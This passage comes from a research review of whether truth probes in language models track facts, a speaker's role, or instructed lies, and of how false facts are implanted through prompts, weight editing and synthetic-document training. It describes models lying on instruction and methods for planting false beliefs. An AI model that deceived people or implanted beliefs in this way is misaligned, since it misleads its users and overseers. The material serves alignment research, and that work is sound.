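After both conversations, the retrained probe still separated true from false answers to the general questions, but its margin on the topic questions became negative. For example, the probe had scored "No" as the factual answer to whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences), but it favoured "Yes" after the conversation. Philosophers dispute the answers to such questions, so the chakras result is clearer.

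The probe's stability on general questions is partly a result of how the researchers chose its layer. They chose it by accuracy on held-out general questions, including accuracy after the conversation being studied, which favoured layers where the probe stayed accurate on general facts. But they also checked other layers. From about layer 24 to 26, where the probe first became reliable, it always did worse on the topic questions than on the general ones. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, was less stable and often scored below chance even on general facts after a conversation.

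The probe inverted in much the same way when the researchers gave Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies. They also scripted a debate between two copies of a language model, one arguing that they were conscious and the other that they weren't. The probe's scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

Adding another exchange to the end of the chakras conversation reversed some of the change. In this exchange, the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin on chakra questions moved most of the way towards the correct side but stayed negative. The margin on general facts unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The probe's confidence about a fact can therefore change a good deal without a similar change in the answers.

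The smaller Gemma 3 12B gave similar but somewhat weaker results, and the 4B version showed little reliable change on the topic questions. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether size itself matters or whether the 4B model makes less use of a long conversation.

The researchers also tried to change Gemma's answers by shifting its activations, just before it replied, along a direction that normally made "Yes" more likely. On the chakra questions, the same shift made "No" more likely when the prompt included the conversation. On the consciousness questions, the shift had a similar effect with and without the conversation. This shows that a conversation can change the effect of shifting activations along a direction, but the experiment doesn't test the factuality probe, which used activations at the answer itself.

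### Stories

In two further prompts, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one. The first story described a civilisation living inside the sun, and the second described a language model, also named Gemma, that becomes conscious. The user then asked the questions as ordinary queries. The first story hardly changed the probe's scores. The second changed them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.

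The text was in the model's own turn in both the stories and the conversations, so authorship alone can't explain the difference. The model made the claims in its own voice in the conversations, while in the stories it wrote about someone else and then went back to being an assistant. The second story may have had more effect because its main character shared the model's name.

The questions were about the real world, so this doesn't show that Gemma fails to represent what is true in a story. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask what happens in the story, as with Mara's trip to the Moon.

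Some evidence suggests that facts about fiction and facts about the world share a direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts from fiction and descriptions of ethical or unethical acts. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so a probe trained on facts about the world could classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true of the novel. The shared direction therefore can't represent only what is true in the world. But the model's training data included these novels, so the result doesn't show how it would treat a new story in a prompt.

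### Instructions to lie

In the chakras conversation, the model makes false claims as if it meant them. An instruction to lie is different, because a liar is supposed to know the truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave tuned models the same statements under three instructions: to be honest and assess the statement correctly, simply to assess it, or to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly. On plain statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the dishonest one. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 98% and 16%.

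The paper's results don't support its claim that all the models it tested readily followed the deceptive instruction. When told to lie, Llama 3.1 70B was still right 60% of the time, and Gemma 2 2B was right 49% of the time, which is about what guessing would give. Negated statements were harder for Llama 3.1 8B to lie about, and it was right on 32% of them.

Long and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B at the last token before the reply. The probes predicted the instructed answer, "True" or "False", under all three instructions, and did best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that the activations still represent the facts and that later layers switch the answer. The probe results can't establish this, because under the deceptive instruction the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Swapping a truth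 probe's two labels therefore turns it into an equally accurate probe for the instructed answer.

The study also used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. The average features under the honest and neutral instructions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Those under the deceptive instruction differed much more, mainly between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. However, the averages combined true and false statements, so if a model swapped its representations of the two, the swap would largely cancel out in a balanced set. The measured shift more likely reflects the instruction itself, including words such as "dishonest". The study did not test whether changing these features changes the answer.

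An older experiment gives better evidence on where the lie arises. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) trained probes on Llama 2 70B Chat under an honest prompt and tested them under a lying prompt, then did the reverse. Many probes still worked in the early and middle layers, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell to as little as 10%, which means their predictions had inverted. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying only the outputs of the 46 most important attention heads raised it to 83%.

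The results suggest that the model first computes whether the statement is true and then inverts the result. Because Campbell and colleagues probed the end of the prompt, where the model is preparing its reply, the late inversion may affect only the coming answer. Gemma's conversations don't show this sequence, since the probe's readings on the topic questions were already inverted at the first layers where it worked. The two experiments probed different tokens in different models, but the contrast suggests that lying on request and playing a role may work differently inside a model.

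### How a probe's training labels settle what it reads

The retrained Gemma probe shows that researchers can find a direction whose readings are unaffected by one particular instruction. Ying and colleagues found a direction whose readings depend on such an instruction. They put true and false statements after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because a false statement complies with that request, they labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies.

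With these labels, a probe that tracks truth in the world should score close to 0, and one that tracks the expected answer should score close to 1. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of statement scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so they tracked neither property well. But a probe trained on all the data together, including the pretended dishonesty, did well on everything. To do so, it had to favour true statements in ordinary prompts and false ones after the request to pretend.

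Tuned models therefore have two directions, one that tracks the facts even when the expected answer reverses and one that changes with the expected answer. A probe trained only on ordinary prompts may find a direction anywhere between them. Lampinen and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both chose labels that required the direction they found, so finding either direction doesn't show which one the model relies on.

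Even an instruction unrelated to lying can change a probe's direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared statements on their own with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the truth directions for simple facts in the two settings were almost perpendicular. The question didn't remove the information, since probes trained on simple sums after it carried over to facts about cities slightly better, with an average score of 1.0 instead of 0.96. Directions found with different wordings of the question also resembled one another. A control with the same final punctuation gave consistent results in the relevant layers. So a probe may fail after an instruction because the model has started to evaluate the statement, whether it judges the statement true or false.

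### Characters with false beliefs

Naming a character changed the probe's scores far less than the conversations did. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of particular periods. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief in an ether that carries light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A probe for truth in the world should give both sets low scores, while a probe for what the character would call true should score the first set much higher.

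With a system prompt describing the character, Llama answered every question about its identity in character. But its scores for the character's false beliefs were only slightly higher than those for the other false statements, a difference that appeared for all 15 characters. Adding up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life to the prompt also had little effect. Training on examples of the character's speech raised the score for the false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Some heavier kinds of training raised such scores by 0.12 to 0.28 in the same model.

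The answers also suggest that the model is weakly committed to the role's beliefs. After the lighter training, Llama maintained 14% of the character's false claims when challenged, compared with 65% of true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often withdrew a false claim but kept speaking as the character.

The results may differ from those of the Gemma study because the Gemma conversations contained the claims the probe was tested on, or similar ones, and the model had apparently spent several turns making them. The facts about Darwin's life included nothing about the ether. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed each statement in the user's turn, where it might not count as something the character says, but this is a less likely explanation because they report that moving the statements to the assistant's turn didn't change the results much.

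Sturgeon's probes also have limits. For prompted characters, the researchers used their base-model probe, which they had trained on plain text without a chat layout. In Llama, it transferred well to chat prompts at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. However, they found that the direction separating believed from rejected falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, which makes it less likely that their probe was only detecting what the character would say.

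### Whether Qwen3 predicts its own mistakes

An informal research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, tested a related question using only the model's answers. A tuned model might work out what the assistant called Qwen would say, including any mistakes Qwen would make (the "predictor" hypothesis), or it might answer as Qwen, using everything it has learned (the "just-persona" hypothesis). To distinguish between these, the researchers wrote documents saying that Qwen holds a false belief. In one set, Qwen wrongly believes that lipoic acid doesn't help a certain enzyme work.

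The mistaken speaker in a prompt can also be the model itself. Researchers put up to 30,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, in which a claim about lipoic acid is false but Qwen would be expected to assert it. They then asked the model 16 questions, half about Qwen's belief and half about the chemistry. The model accepted that Qwen held the false belief but didn't adopt it when answering about the chemistry. It made no difference whether the system prompt called the model Qwen or Claude.

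When the researchers trained the model on about 20,000 such documents instead, it did give the false answer more often when the system prompt called it Qwen, and most often when told to play Qwen. The effect was much weaker for mistakes that could hurt the user, such as a false belief about how a toxic gas forms. It also varied between facts. For example, training on the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space affected the answers just as much under the Claude prompt.

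The note concludes that the model behaves mostly as though it is Qwen, with some signs of prediction. It acknowledges that a system prompt naming Qwen may work as an instruction to imitate the Qwen in the documents. The test in the prompt was also artificial, since a user had supposedly pasted in many documents about the assistant's odd beliefs. In a similar test with documents saying that Qwen refuses harmless questions about China, the model's behaviour changed, slightly more under the name Claude than under the name Qwen, so it is hard to attribute the result to prediction of Qwen.

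### Three explanations of the inverted scores

The Gemma results have at least three possible explanations. The model may have changed its estimate of the facts and now treat claims about chakras as true. It may instead represent what someone in its current role would call correct. Or the probe may never have measured truth and may give unreliable scores on prompts unlike its training data. The table shows how well each explanation fits the evidence.

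| Result | Changed estimate | Current role | Probe never measured truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probe inverts on opposite day | Hard to explain | Predicted | Predicted |
| Retrained probe inverts on the topic but not on general facts | Predicted | Predicted | Possible |
| Scores alternate between the two debaters | Hard to explain | Predicted | Possible |
| Stories have little effect | Predicted if the model discounts fiction | Predicted | Possible |
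| Named characters have little effect | Predicted | Hard to explain | Possible |

The debate is the best evidence against a changed estimate. If one side's arguments had changed the model's estimate, it wouldn't change again each time the other side spoke. Announcing a game of opposites also gives no reason to revise an estimate about the Fortune 500. Still, the recovery after the model's self-criticism was only partial, so the earlier claims may have had some lasting effect.

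The third explanation has the weakness of being compatible with almost any result. If the probe had simply broken down in long conversations, it should have done badly on general facts as well, but Gemma's probe kept working on those. The third explanation therefore has to specify what the probe measures instead, and the obvious candidate is what the current speaker would say. If so, the second and third explanations largely agree that the model represents the role's answer and that the probe was measuring this all along.

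Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation and are cautious about calling the changes "beliefs". But if the simplest version of that explanation were right, the retrained probe should have been unaffected, because its training data included cases where the expected answer was false. The role-play explanation would fit the result if the probe tracks what the speaker takes to be true, as it may. The speaker's view of the facts stays the same on opposite day, when it knows them and says the reverse, but may change in the chakras conversation, where it appears to mean what it says.

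Two versions of the tour guide would test this. In both, the guide says that the Lorn bridge opened in 1931, and the prompt makes clear that it did not. One guide has misread the plaque and is sincere, while the other has read it correctly and is lying. A probe for truth according to the text should give both answers a low score, and a probe for the expected answer should give both a high score. A probe for what the speaker believes should give a high score only to the mistaken guide's answer.

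The results for Darwin also count against the changed version, since Darwin was sincere about the ether. A system prompt may be too weak a frame, or the two studies' probes may measure different things. Running both probes on both kinds of prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether base models do the same

Almost all the experiments on conversations, deceptive instructions and named characters used tuned models. Poulis and colleagues say they chose tuned models because these are more likely to follow an instruction to evaluate a statement. One possible exception is a Mistral model that Long and colleagues list under the name of its base version. It was correct on 92% of plain statements even when told to lie. If it was the base model, it may not have followed the instruction. The researchers ran their probes only on Llama and Gemma, not on this model.

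The closest comparison uses cases that Ying and colleagues collected, in which a model dropped its original answer to a science or maths question for a wrong one preferred by a user claiming to be an expert. Probes trained on definitions, logic, fiction and facts about the world scored 0.74 on these cases in the base versions of both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the tuned versions. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Tuning therefore seems to separate this kind of false answer from other falsehoods, but agreeing with a supposed expert is different from lying on request or playing a role.

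The method used on Gemma would work on a base model with little change, because the researchers supplied both answers and the model didn't have to follow instructions or produce a reply. The debate could be written as a script with two named speakers, which is common in pretraining data. If the scores also alternated between the speakers in a base model, instruction tuning couldn't be the cause. If they didn't, tuning might tie the probe's scores to the role the model is playing.

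## Reading a statement compared with being trained on it

Training Qwen3-32B on the documents about lipoic acid changed its answers about the chemistry, but putting them in its prompt did not. The amount of text also differed, but the contrast isn't surprising, because reading and training are quite different processes.

### What happens to the bridge sentence

When a model reads "The following is not true: the Lorn bridge opened in 1931" in a prompt, its weights don't change. Activations at later tokens can combine "not true" with "1931", so the model can answer "No" when then asked whether the bridge opened in 1931. Without the prompt, the model has no record of the denial.

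Training on the sentence starts in the same way but then changes the model. The training software works out how a small change in each weight would change the total penalty. These slopes together are the gradient. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. For a weight $w$, a total penalty $L$ and a step size $\eta$, the simplest form of this update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

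At the last word, this makes "1931" more likely after "The following is not true: the Lorn bridge opened in", which is a good prediction because the document did continue that way. But the penalty doesn't depend on when the bridge opened, and it doesn't specify how likely "1931" should become after "The Lorn bridge opened in" without the denial.

Suppose the score for "1931" is the sum of five weights, one for a feature of the frame and four for features of the statement. A weight is added only when its feature is present. All five start at 0, and 99 other years keep a score of 0 throughout. The gradient is the same for all five weights, so they grow by the same amount. If training raises their sum to 6, each weight is 1.2.

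| Prompt | Score for "1931" | Probability of "1931" |
|---|---|---|
| Either version, before training | 0 | 0.01 |
| With "The following is not true", after training | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| Without it, after training | 4.8 | 0.55 |

This model has learned the date from a sentence that denies it. With a sixth feature, present only when the frame and the statement occurred together, it could have predicted the sentence equally well without learning the date. If only that feature's weight had risen, to 6, the penalty at "1931" would still be 0.22, but the probability of "1931" without the frame would have stayed at 0.01. The sentence alone doesn't determine which of the two a model learns. In a real network, the frame also changes the activations over the statement, so only experiments can show how much of the update carries over to the plain prompt.

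Later text can favour the second solution. If the document goes on to say that the bridge opened in 1934, a model that takes the denial into account will predict the correction better. But when a denial comes after the statement, the model predicts the statement's words before reaching the denial, so the penalty on those words is the same as for a plain assertion.

### Goldberg and Gardner on denials in training

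In May 2026, the language-processing researchers Yoav Goldberg and Matt Gardner disagreed about what a model's ability to read a denial implies for training. Goldberg held that answering a question about a denial doesn't show that the denial governs learning. His argument can be spelled out as follows:

1. A model that has a denial in its prompt can answer a question about it correctly.
2. To do so, it has to combine the denial with the statement when the question calls for it.
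3. Training on the same text asks no such question and rewards only the prediction of its tokens.
4. So the correct answer doesn't show that the denial determines what the model learns from the text.

Gardner replied that the weights and activations are the same at the start of training. His reply can also be put in steps:

1. Before the first update, the model in training has the same weights as the model that reads the prompt.
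2. The same weights and the same text produce the same activations.
3. So if the activations represent the denial during reading, they also represent it when training begins.

Both conclusions can be true. Gardner's conclusion rules out the idea that a model can represent a denial in a prompt but not in training. The gradient depends on the activations that represent the denial, so the denial can influence the update. But the toy model also represents the frame and still learns the date, so the presence of this information doesn't determine how it will affect the update.

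Goldberg's conclusion means that we can't infer what a model would learn from a denied statement just by looking at how it reads one, but it doesn't show that denials have no effect on learning. The conclusion is also stronger if the model combines the denial with the statement only when someone asks. In the test with objects in boxes, the model seemed to retrieve facts when asked instead of keeping a summary. If denials work the same way, the activations over the bare sentence are the same in reading and training, but the model computes the activations that produce "No" only when a question follows.

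### Supplying a false fact by prompt, editing or training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared reading with training directly. They tried to make the tuned model Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods:

- **Prompting.** Another language model wrote 20 system prompts that were meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
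- **Editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed selected weights to replace one association with another, such as a cake-baking temperature of 350°F with 450°F.
- **Training on synthetic documents.** A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted. The researchers trained the model on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

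Prompting and training both led the model to use the false fact in new tasks. For example, a model given the wrong baking temperature might use it in code for a smart oven or in an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Editing mostly failed to do this, but the comparison puts editing at a disadvantage, because each fact came with several paragraphs of background and the method handles only short associations.

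When the researchers challenged the false fact, the prompted model often gave it up, but the trained model usually kept it unless it was blatantly false. In one test, they told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer according to what it "actually" believed. They also asked it to find errors in a text that supported the fact, and had a second language model argue against the fact over four turns. When they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on six of the facts, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to its answers.

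Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting doesn't change what a model believes. The tests show that models give up a prompted fact more easily than one they were trained on. But a prompted model that gives up the fact may just be following a new instruction over an old one, while a trained model has no passage in its prompt to disregard. Dropping the prompt's claim is also the right response to a question about the world. To test whether the prompted model still represents the fact as true according to the text, the researchers would have had to ask it what the text claimed.

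Even after training on a claim, a model could treat it differently depending on the task. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A fact in a prompt takes effect after one reading, whereas facts learned through training usually took effect only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Training on paraphrases of a single description was enough for the model to answer direct questions, but it used the fact much more widely after training on many different kinds of document.

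Slocum and colleagues also tried training on conversations instead of documents. The model absorbed the false fact less well when training counted prediction errors only in the assistant's replies, as in ordinary instruction tuning. The conversations worked as well as the documents when training also counted errors in the user's turns.

### What the activations show

The researchers next tested whether a probe would classify the implanted facts as true. They trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, using the activations at the last token in layer 35. Whether the model had been prompted with the false fact or trained on it, the probe usually classified that fact as true and the fact it replaced as false. The most blatant falsehoods were again the exception. On this measure, a convincing prompt changed the activations much as training did.

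A stricter probe, by contrast, recognised most implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false, labelling the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining topic. It missed only some of the falsehoods that the model had learned from documents: all the events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five events from before then.

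Slocum and colleagues write in their introduction that the distinct activations of prompted facts indicate that the model "knows" they are false. That claim is too strong, because the strict probe also identified many trained facts that the model defended under challenge. They also warn that a probe might identify a fact by traces of how the model learned it. They found that one strict probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text was. The reliance on normality may be due to the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words for surprise.

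In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a different method, which translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes more likely in the output. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, measured right after the model read a fact in its system prompt.

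| Model | Fact in the prompt | Words for falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on a false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on a false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |

The original model's activations pointed to words for falsity before anyone asked a question. Gardner's reply implies that the same activations would be available at the start of training on that text. Yet the signal was gone after training on documents that asserted the false claim. A model can evidently learn a false claim even if it initially registers a conflict with stored knowledge. These documents contained no denial, so the result doesn't show how one would affect learning.

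The original Qwen model's signal seems to conflict with the results from the ordinary probe, which classified most prompted facts as true in Llama. The two studies used different models and measures. Slocum and colleagues' prompts were elaborate attempts at persuasion, while Sutradhar and Roger usually supplied a single sentence. The longer, more detailed text may have had more effect, as with the false claims about Messi.

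Training on one false fact also affected models' judgements about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, including a mineral, a river and a bridge, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, compared with 34% across 25 models that had each trained on documents about a single false fact. All 25 still recognised real things as real. A model trained in this way might be more likely to accept that there is a Lorn bridge, even if no document mentioned one.

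### Documents that warn they are false

The closest test of Goldberg's point is to train a model on a false document with a warning. Slocum and colleagues began each document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. The warnings weakened the model's acceptance of blatant falsehoods, but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. The model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked, so it could read the warning correctly and still learn the false claim.

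One version did prevent the model from learning the false facts. The researchers trained it on conversations whose system prompt listed the facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the system prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Another possibility is that the model could predict the replies from the facts in the system prompt without having to store them. This can't be the full explanation, because the detailed warnings also summarised the false facts and did not prevent learning.

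Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained Qwen3-8B on false documents with and without such markings. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another described an invented dentist in Portland. Penman also used short texts about 24 invented novelists and about 50 invented subjects from different fields. An answer counted as resisting the claim if it was coherent and treated the claim as false. An answer that accepted the premise and added details, such as the dentist's opening hours, did not count.

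The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the claim.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents marked as false | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Plain documents, plus copying a model that has read a warning | 95 | 100 | – | – |
| Plain documents, with edited gradients | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

The markings before and after the text made almost no difference. The drop from 30% to 0% for the dentist isn't good evidence that the markings did harm, because the figure for plain documents has a margin of error of 20 points. The dentist is more like the Lorn bridge than Sheeran is, because the model has no stored knowledge about the dentist that could contradict the documents.

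In the third row, Penman gave a copy of the model the false claim along with a statement that it was fictional. This copy answered questions about the claim, and the model in training learned to match its answers while it trained on the plain documents. The penalty for failing to match the answers depends on whether the model treats the claim as fiction, unlike the penalty for mispredicting the documents. The method relies on the copy having correctly read the statement that the claim was fictional, so its success fits the view that a model can read such a statement correctly in a prompt but fail to learn it from training.

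The last row uses small networks that Penman calls Goggles, which change the gradient before each update. In the bridge example, this would be like correcting the slope before using it in the update. Penman trained the networks on about 40,000 synthetic documents about some 4,000 subjects, plus four existing sets of about 10,000 documents each. After each practice run, Penman penalized the networks if the language model's answers differed from those of a copy that had been told the content was fictional. Penman then stopped training the networks and used them on new documents that carried no warning.

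A second version taught the model that an AI safety organisation had planted the documents as a test, and the model resisted the claims in 90% to 99% of its answers. It mentioned this origin mostly when asked whether the claim was real, and never in response to neutral questions.

These results show that a model's weights can store a claim together with the information that it is fictional, but that information came from the networks that edited the gradient, so the results don't show that a model can learn it from a warning in the text. Penman tested the method on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and the method stopped working when the updates were smaller than those used to train the networks. The exact figures are slightly uncertain because the appendix gives 90% for both of the high Sheeran results in the table.

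### Labels that earlier training has made useful

A label can affect learning if it was useful in earlier training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a base Pythia model on definitions marked with random strings. The model later learned more from new definitions when they carried the string that had marked reliable ones. The researchers did not find this effect when they put the definitions in the prompt. The model used those definitions to answer questions, but its weights were not updated, so the string could not affect training.

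The strings could affect the model more than the evidence about individual definitions did. In one version, only 95% of the definitions marked with the reliable string were true, but the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed the true definitions marked with the unreliable string.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the gradient. Before the second round of training, they computed the update that each new definition would cause and the update that training on the matching questions and answers would cause. The two updates pointed in more similar directions for definitions with the reliable string, so learning such a definition would also move the model towards the matching answers. This shows how a label could influence an update, but the researchers don't know what produces the alignment. They suspected it was a side effect of training on small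 batches of text. The effect shrank with larger batches, but overall performance also fell.

A small additional experiment replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first round of training. The model learned more from the "is" definitions than from the "is not" ones when tested on whom an alias referred to, but not when tested on that person's attributes, such as the country where they lived. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report this only in a footnote, without figures, but it is direct evidence that a denial can affect what a base model learns, at least on some questions.

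Slocum and colleagues found no comparable effect from more natural signs of reliability. When they rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none, the model absorbed the claims equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random strings had reliably predicted which definitions would help with the questions, but an institution's name in a synthetic document may not have given the model any such advantage.

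### Training a model to accept what it reads

Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to train a model to treat a fact in its prompt as it treats facts learned in training. They put a false fact in a marked field of the system prompt, followed by a document that took the fact for granted. They computed the training loss only on the document, so the model read the fact but wasn't trained to predict it. After doing this for thousands of facts, they tested the model on facts it hadn't seen.

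On simple questions, the original model answered in line with the false fact, without citing the prompt as its source, 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The trained model still maintained a false fact after two challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Words for falsity almost disappeared from the activations at the end of the marked field, averaging 0.013 in the top ten.

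These facts were less secure than those that models had learned from documents about a single fact, especially when a question assumed the truth. In this model, the count of falsity words also didn't predict which individual facts would survive a challenge. The method didn't work equally well in every model. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion weights followed the false facts in about 90% of cases, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%.

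The 8-billion-parameter model also cited the prompt more often for events dated after its original training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to its lack of prior knowledge about those events. The same would apply to the Lorn bridge, since the prompt is the only source a model could cite for it.
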